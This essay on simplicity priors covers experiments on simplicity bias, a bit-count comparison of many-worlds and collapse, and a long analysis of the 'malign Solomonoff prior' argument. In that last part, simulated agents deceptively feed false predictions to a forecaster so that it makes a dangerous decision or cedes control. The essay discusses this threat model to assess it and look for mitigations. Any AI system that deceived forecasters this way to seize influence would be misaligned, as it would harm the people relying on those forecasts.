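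A two-part description of data consists of a model and the extra bits that pick out the data from everything the model allows. As we try more complex models, the total length of the description stays level until a model captures some new structure, and then drops. Under the length and algorithmic priors, the chance of another drop roughly halves with each extra bit of model complexity that brings no improvement.

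Suppose we have tried all models of up to 100 bits, and the best total description has 200 bits. After a long stretch without progress, finding a shorter description is about 99 times more likely under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior. If we find one, it should save about 50 bits under the algorithmic prior and 2 under the length prior. The expected saving is therefore about 2,475 times larger under the algorithmic prior, although it may still be tiny. Under the speed prior, the expected saving is close to zero, because any remaining improvement would take an astronomically long computation.

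These results assume running times that no real computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested them on three small systems, with a limit of 100,000 steps:

- about 120 million 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end
- about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, a cellular automaton
- about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck

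In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, especially under the algorithmic prior. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in theory because the running times were modest. The two priors differed least for Rule 110, where even the fastest programs need some time to produce anything.

The agreement is encouraging because the three systems work in very different ways. But the experiment can't show which prior describes the world correctly. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reweighted the same outputs according to each prior and calculated what would follow, without measuring how frequent simple outputs are.

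### Neural networks as one more system

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Choosing the parameters at random gives a random function, so we can treat the parameters as the input and the function as the output. We can write a Boolean function, whose inputs and answers are all 0 or 1, as a string that lists its answer to every possible combination of inputs. With seven inputs, this string has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 different functions.

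*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet the conditions for simplicity bias, because a short program can compute a network's output for every input from its parameters, and there are far more parameter settings than functions.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. According to Sterkenburg, they sampled random parameters for a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next, and recorded the Boolean function each sample produced. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^-K̃, where K̃ is again a Lempel–Ziv estimate. A function with an estimate of 20 bits would thus be about a thousand times more probable than one with 30. The results were similar when they sampled the parameters differently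 or used other complexity measures.

Mingard and colleagues treat these probabilities as the network's prior, which training then updates. They suggest that a prior that favours simple functions may help explain why trained networks do so well on new data, provided the data are simple in the same sense. They also note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's theory, which keeps every hypothesis and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight.

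Sterkenburg finds the experiment interesting but objects to the comparison with Solomonoff. He argued earlier that every computable predictor favours some kind of simplicity, so he doesn't think a match with one popular compressor shows that a network approximates "the" universal prior. He thinks the match identifies a particular inductive bias, and that the remaining work is to find out which data suit that bias.

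I think he is right about the universal prior, but the match still shows that networks and ordinary compressors favour some of the same patterns. Lempel and Ziv designed their method decades earlier and for a different purpose, so the experiment could have failed, as it did for the random matrix.

The two priors should clearly differ on pseudorandom data. Suppose a 300-bit program generates a million bits that look random. M would lose at most about 300 bits on them, plus a constant, whereas a Lempel–Ziv compressor would barely compress them. According to the 2018 paper, neural networks should also fail on the output of a good pseudorandom generator.

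### From random inputs to real data

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the random inputs themselves. The results can therefore show what a simple system does with random inputs, but not whether a given set of real data came from such a system. Dingle and colleagues leave open how many of the patterns scientists study come from such systems, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers still can't say exactly which systems will show the bias.

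The World Bank series are an exception because nobody generated them from random inputs. Even so, the simpler of two patterns was more frequent about 80 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence of simplicity bias in real data, though only for economic series reduced to 16 bits. Smooth growth would produce many of the same simple strings, so the result doesn't show that random programs generated the series.

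To apply Levin's theorem to a natural system, we would need reason to think that the system runs something like random programs. It isn't enough that the universe can support universal computers. Alaskandarani and Dingle give the example of a desktop computer that only folds random RNA sequences. The computer could run any program, but its outputs will include the same rare simple shapes as before, and the digits of pi won't appear. Similarly, the weather in London may be capable of elaborate computation, but it is far from clear that it performs any.

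How much this matters depends on what we use simplicity bias for. Some researchers use it to explain why symmetrical shapes are common in biology, and Alaskandarani and Dingle see no difficulty there, because the bias persists even if many simple shapes are rare. Forecasting is harder, because upper limits on two probabilities don't give us the odds between them. If the limit is 2^-10 for one continuation of a series and 2^-20 for another, the first, simpler one may still be less likely, because its probability may be far below its limit.

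## Judging an argument from simplicity, with two disputes worked through

Anyone who claims that one explanation is simpler than another has to estimate the length of both. We can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Name the data. Write down exactly which record the program has to output, and choose the reference machine before looking at it.
2. Write a bit budget for each hypothesis, with entries for its laws, its starting conditions, the place where the data appear, and any random outcomes.
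3. Cross out the costs that both budgets share.
4. Check whether the remaining gap exceeds the sum of the two translation constants, as the ranking rule requires.
5. Add the evidence, which is the number of bits of log loss that one hypothesis saves over the other on the record.
6. Check the scoring rule, especially if the forecast will guide an all-or-nothing guess or an irreversible decision.

An example from Yudkowsky's *Decoherence is Simple* (2008) shows why we should specify the data first. A lottery sells a million tickets, one of them to a friend of ours. The friend argues that "I will win" is simpler than "someone will win" because it mentions only one person and one ticket. But if the data are the winner's name, a program for "I will win" needs about 20 bits to single out the friend. A program for "someone will win" doesn't need those bits, but it has a log loss of about 20 bits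 because it gives the actual winner a probability of one in a million.

If the friend wins ten lotteries in a row, the first program still needs only 20 bits for the name, while the second loses 199 bits. Yudkowsky concludes that a theory should be penalized for what it has to mention explicitly.

### Many-worlds or collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its wavefunction, which gives each possible state a number called an amplitude. When a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, the wavefunction splits into two equal parts, one in which the photon passes through and one in which it bounces off. Yet a detector behind the mirror either clicks or doesn't.

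Collapse theories explain this by adding that a measurement removes every part of the wavefunction except one. Which part remains is random, and each part's probability is the square of its amplitude (the Born rule). In the many-worlds interpretation, no part disappears. The detector and the person watching it become part of the wavefunction, which then has one branch with a click and one without.

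Under the universal prior, only the length of a program reduces its weight, and a short program can generate any number of worlds. Yudkowsky therefore calls it "bad math" to make the common objection that many-worlds violates Occam's razor by adding a vast number of worlds. He compares the other worlds to a spaceship that has travelled so far that no signal from it can ever reach us. A theory in which the ship then ceases to exist contains fewer objects, but it needs an extra law to remove the ship. On his view, collapse is the same kind of extra law, and a program for it would need extra code.

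He adds that a penalty for size has a bad record. People once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because that would mean many more stars.

Yudkowsky is right that the number of worlds doesn't reduce a program's weight, at least under M. Under the speed prior it would, because simulating extra branches takes time. He notes, though, that simulating a wavefunction takes exponential computation under any interpretation.

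Critics reply that the program has to output one observer's data. A program that simulates the whole wavefunction and prints every branch doesn't do this, just as a program that prints the digits of pi doesn't predict a record that appears somewhere in them. The many-worlds program therefore has to specify a branch, which takes one bit for each measurement with two equally likely outcomes.

This is correct, but the collapse program needs just as many extra bits, because it has to choose an outcome at random and the random bits come from its input. The bit counts below, for a record of 1,000 photons, are illustrative, since *Decoherence is Simple* gives no length for either program.

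| Entry | Many-worlds, in bits | Collapse, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation and starting state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finding the detector and encoding its clicks | 500 | 500 |
| Born rule | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 outcomes with even odds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Following one branch | 20 | 0 |
| Deleting the other branches | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 2,580 | 2,610 |

The first four entries cancel, and many-worlds leads by 30 bits, or odds of about a billion to one. But the last two entries serve the same purpose, keeping the other branches out of the record. A program that deletes branches needs a rule for when to delete them, while one that keeps them needs a rule for which later outcomes belong to the branch it is following. It isn't obvious which rule is shorter, so the true gap could favour either side.

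One could argue that collapse should get the 1,000 bits back, because only one branch is left and nobody has to specify which. A LessWrong post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, uses this kind of reasoning in a thought experiment. A coin toss determines whether a person is copied. Specifying one of two copies takes an extra bit, so the person should assign a probability of one half to being uncopied and one quarter to being each copy. Someone then shoots one of the copies. According to the post, specifying the survivor no longer takes the extra bit, so the probabilities become one half for being uncopied and one half for being the surviving copy.

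A commenter answered that a hypothesis has to account for the person's whole history of experiences. Surviving rules out one of the two quarters, and rescaling what remains gives two thirds and one third. I think the commenter is right, at least if no simple rule picks out the survivor in advance. A random collapse has no such rule, so specifying the surviving branch still takes a bit even after the other branch is deleted.

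The Born rule matters more when the odds are uneven. Suppose the mirror lets 90 per cent of the photons through. Over 1,000 photons, a many-worlds program that picks between the two branches at even odds loses 1,000 bits, while one that uses the squared amplitudes loses about 469. A 60-bit rule therefore makes up for its own length after about 113 photons. If many-worlds needs this rule as separate code, the 60 bits cancel out of the comparison. If physicists could derive the rule from the wave equation alone, many-worlds might save the 60 bits and increase its lead to 90 bits. Physicists have proposed several derivations, but none is generally accepted.

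Both 30 and 90 bits are far below the 700 that the ranking rule required for constants of 300 and 400. A plausible shortcut would also reverse the ranking. If a machine had a built-in instruction that picked one item from a list at random, with probability set by the item's squared size, and overwrote the list with that item, collapse would take only a few bits to specify. A many-worlds program would have to copy the list first, which would make it longer. Such a machine would be unusual, but it wouldn't need a theory of physics built into it.

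Ordinary measurements add no evidence, because each outcome has the same probability under both programs. But a theory that specifies when collapse happens could make different predictions. For example, if a device splits a particle's path and then recombines the two parts, interference can send every particle to the same detector. If the wavefunction collapses before the parts recombine, half the particles go to a second detector instead.

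Suppose a theory says that objects above a certain mass always collapse, and an experiment with heavier objects finds all of them at the first detector. Each detection then favors many-worlds over that theory by one bit, so 700 detections would favor it by 700 bits.

When a collapse theory makes the same predictions as many-worlds, counting bits settles less than either side claims. It removes the penalty for the number of worlds and the supposed extra penalty for picking a branch, but it doesn't show that collapse needs more code. Finding out would require writing both programs in full, in a language chosen beforehand, and comparing the code for deleting branches with the code for following one. The answer would hold for that language and wouldn't change any forecast of the next detector click.

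### Agents who output our data

In the second dispute, the forecasts themselves are at stake. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that programs which simulate intelligent agents could have enough weight under the universal prior for the agents to control its forecasts. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). It has five steps:

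1. M doesn't penalise running time, so a short program may simulate an entire universe for billions of years.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some simple universes and spreads through them.
3. These agents could work out that a short program generates their universe, and that their behaviour therefore affects M. They could also work out that people in other universes might use M to make important decisions.
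4. They could choose a place in their universe that a short program would read, and write there a copy of the data that one of these decision-makers sees.
5. The program that reads this place predicts the decision-maker's data correctly and keeps its weight. At an important moment, the agents could write something false and so influence the decision.

Xu uses an invented programming language to show why the shortest program might take such a detour. The language accepts a Python command only if every letter in it appears ten times in a row. The shortest way to write most programs is to write one command with repeated letters that runs ordinary Python, and write the rest normally. In the same way, the shortest program for our data might run another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

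### The two budgets

Xu's example of a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the state of their neighbours. He guesses that it takes 6 bytes to specify the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for instructions to read a certain cell at certain times, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe of this kind.

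The direct description of our data has to specify our laws and starting conditions and then locate the data. We will assume, for illustration, that the laws and starting conditions take 500 bits. Picking out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe takes about 326 bits if we simply give coordinates.

The agents have to choose our data from everything they could imitate. If they divided their effort among all possible data in proportion to M, our data would get a share of about 2^-826, so choosing it would require 826 bits, the same as the direct description. But the agents care only about data that affect important decisions. If such data make up 2^-s of the total, concentrating on them reduces the number of bits by s.

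| Entry | Direct description, in bits | Simulated agents, in bits | Effect of the reference machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' laws and starting pattern | 0 | 112 | Large |
| The agents' output channel | 0 | 16 | Depends on which cells are easy to specify |
| Our laws and starting conditions, or the choice of which universe to imitate | 500 | 500 | Cancels on any one machine |
| Location of our data, or the choice of whom to imitate | 326 | 326 | Cancels on any one machine |
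| Saving from imitating only important data | 0 | −s | Partly depends on guessing the machine |
| Total | 826 | 954 − s | |

The agents' total is smaller than the direct description's if s exceeds 128. Xu suggests that the agents might care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose forecasters use a machine on which the agents' own universe is simple. This saves 20 to 30 bits. He also assumes that only one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another ten. With a saving of 40 bits, the agents' total is 914, and the direct description is 88 bits shorter.

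A different estimate reverses the result. Suppose our universe's whole history contains a million important decisions based on M. Choosing one of them takes 20 bits instead of 326, which saves the agents 306 bits. Their total falls to 648 bits, and they lead by 178.

Cole Wyeth makes a similar comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He asks whether the agents' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to our particular planet and forecaster. Nothing built into M favors living observers as the source of its data, so the pointer also has to rule out places like the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The agents would ignore those places, so a description that goes through the agents can leave out most of the pointer. Wyeth isn't sure which description is shorter, but he no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed.

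Xu also estimates that the facts behind such a decision, including the choice of machine, amount to at least a megabyte of raw information. A saving that large would far exceed the program length added by simulating another universe. But the shortest program for those facts could be much shorter than a megabyte, because the laws of physics and a location may compress most of them. The saving also can't exceed the length of the direct description, which is only 826 bits in the example.

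A change of machine could reverse either lead, whether 88 or 178 bits. Xu lists lengths of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes for the rules of Life, depending on the language. The shortest and longest differ by 720 bits, several times either lead. He uses the shortest because, he argues, the agents would concentrate on forecasters whose machine favours them. This helps the agents only if our machine is one that favours them.

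### Counting the replies in bits

A program could also search our universe for important decisions without simulating any agents elsewhere. It would make the same saving and then report the data truthfully. Wyeth makes a related point when he says that agents have to evolve by themselves. If the program contained a definition of intelligence, it could use that definition to find our forecaster directly.

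In the example, the truthful program beats the agents if it can recognise an important decision in fewer than 128 bits of code. The size of s no longer matters, because both programs save the same number of bits. Christiano expects the code to be longer, since it would have to include a description of the universal prior itself. The self-interpreters from earlier in the report, at 170 and 232 bits, seem to support him, but we would have to measure them on the same machine as Life to compare them. Their lengths are for binary lambda calculus, while the 48 bits for Life come from whichever language makes Life shortest.

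The agents might also gain by running many simulations. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our world in a universe with the same laws as ours. The budgets then differ only in the starting conditions and the location of the data. Dai argues that each simulation has about the same weight as the real world, so together they would outweigh it by about 40 bits.

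Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they do depends on how the program finds its data. If it searches for a simulation of our world and finds a trillion, it needs 40 more bits to pick one, which cancels the gain. If it uses coordinates, each simulation has its own, and the simulations' weights add up.

The agents also have to guess which place the program reads. The output instructions don't affect the simulated universe, so the agents can't learn them from anything inside it. If there are a million equally likely places and the agents can control 1,000 of them, the guess adds about ten bits. Xu answers that the agents can use many places at once and start with the simplest. The direct description also needs bits to pick our camera from everything in our universe, but its total already includes them.

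The agents' motives also add bits to their total. If one civilisation in a hundred would try this, that adds about seven bits. If a hundred civilisations with different aims try to influence the same decision, their efforts may cancel out. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would add another seven bits. Additions of this size would matter only if the competing totals were close.

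*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) questioned whether the argument makes sense at all. One difficulty raised in the discussion that followed is that agents in a computable universe can't run M. To manipulate a forecaster who can, they would have to predict the behaviour of something with more computing power than they have. This may be possible, since we can sometimes predict a system without reproducing all its calculations, but it is another condition the agents must meet, and the table doesn't include it.

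Wyeth lists further conditions. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early and provide enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes. Our universe should preferably be simple too, because otherwise the agents would have to run far more simulations to include it. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

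### Evidence and the decision

Until the agents write something false, their program and the direct description make the same predictions, like the two hypotheses about green emeralds. But if their program gave interference some probability, each important decision that passes without interference counts against them. Suppose the agents lead by 178 bits and would interfere with a probability of one half at each important decision. Each decision without interference then reduces their lead by one bit, so the lead would last for 178 decisions. If the probability were only 1 per cent, the lead would last for about 12,300.

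Wyeth gives a more general reason to expect the threat to fade. Only finitely many moments have descriptions shorter than any given length, so moments that are easy to specify become rarer as time passes. But this happens slowly, and he accepts that fear of interference could affect a forecaster for many years.

The scoring rule matters most here, because the regret theorem limits log loss but not the harm a wrong guess can do. With a direct description of 826 bits, a forecaster who uses M makes at most 826 wrong guesses on our data, whatever the agents do. But the agents may need only one wrong guess. If their programs hold 99 per cent of the weight when they write a false bit, the forecaster loses less than seven bits of log loss. By then, the forecaster may have built a dangerous machine or handed over control of something important.

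Some proposed solutions change how predictions are used in decisions. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a forecaster who never does what simulators want gives them no reason to simulate it. Another replied that the forecaster still has to act on its beliefs, and a false hypothesis with a large weight looks like any other belief. Xu considers a collective version, in which nobody in any universe trusts M with an important decision, so nobody has a reason to manipulate it. This fails if even a few civilisations don't see the danger.

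Changing the prior might help more. Xu suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using historical details that take a lot of computation to simulate. The agents could then no longer concentrate on forecasters whose machine favours them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits this saves them. Penalising running time would reduce the weight of programs that simulate a whole universe before any agents appear, but it would also reduce the weight of a program that simulates our own universe from its beginning.

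The information vantage point that Ebtekar and colleagues proposed in 2026 would instead shorten the direct description. Suppose the oracle contains physics textbooks, maps and the camera's manual, which let a program specify the camera's next pictures in 100 bits. Simulating the agents would still take 128 bits before they chose whom to imitate, so the direct description would be shorter however large the saving. These numbers are only illustrative, and the oracle might also shorten the agents' program.

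Such changes may not remove the problem. David Matolcsi argued in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that a more general argument works without the universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's post also expects the problem to affect other powerful reasoners if they prefer simple explanations and state their hypotheses directly in terms of their own observations. Such a reasoner's hypotheses must include rules that connect the world to what it observes, and simulated agents may offer a simpler connection. In the table, the complexity of these rules is the complexity of locating our data.

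We can't dismiss the agents just because simulating another universe sounds complicated, since the bit count suggests that going through one may take about as many bits as specifying a location in our own. Whether the agents lead depends mainly on s, which nobody has measured. If s is large, we also need to know whether recognising an important decision takes more code than simulating a universe that produces agents. We would have to measure all these lengths on the machine the forecaster actually uses, since switching languages can change the length of Life's rules alone by 720 bits.
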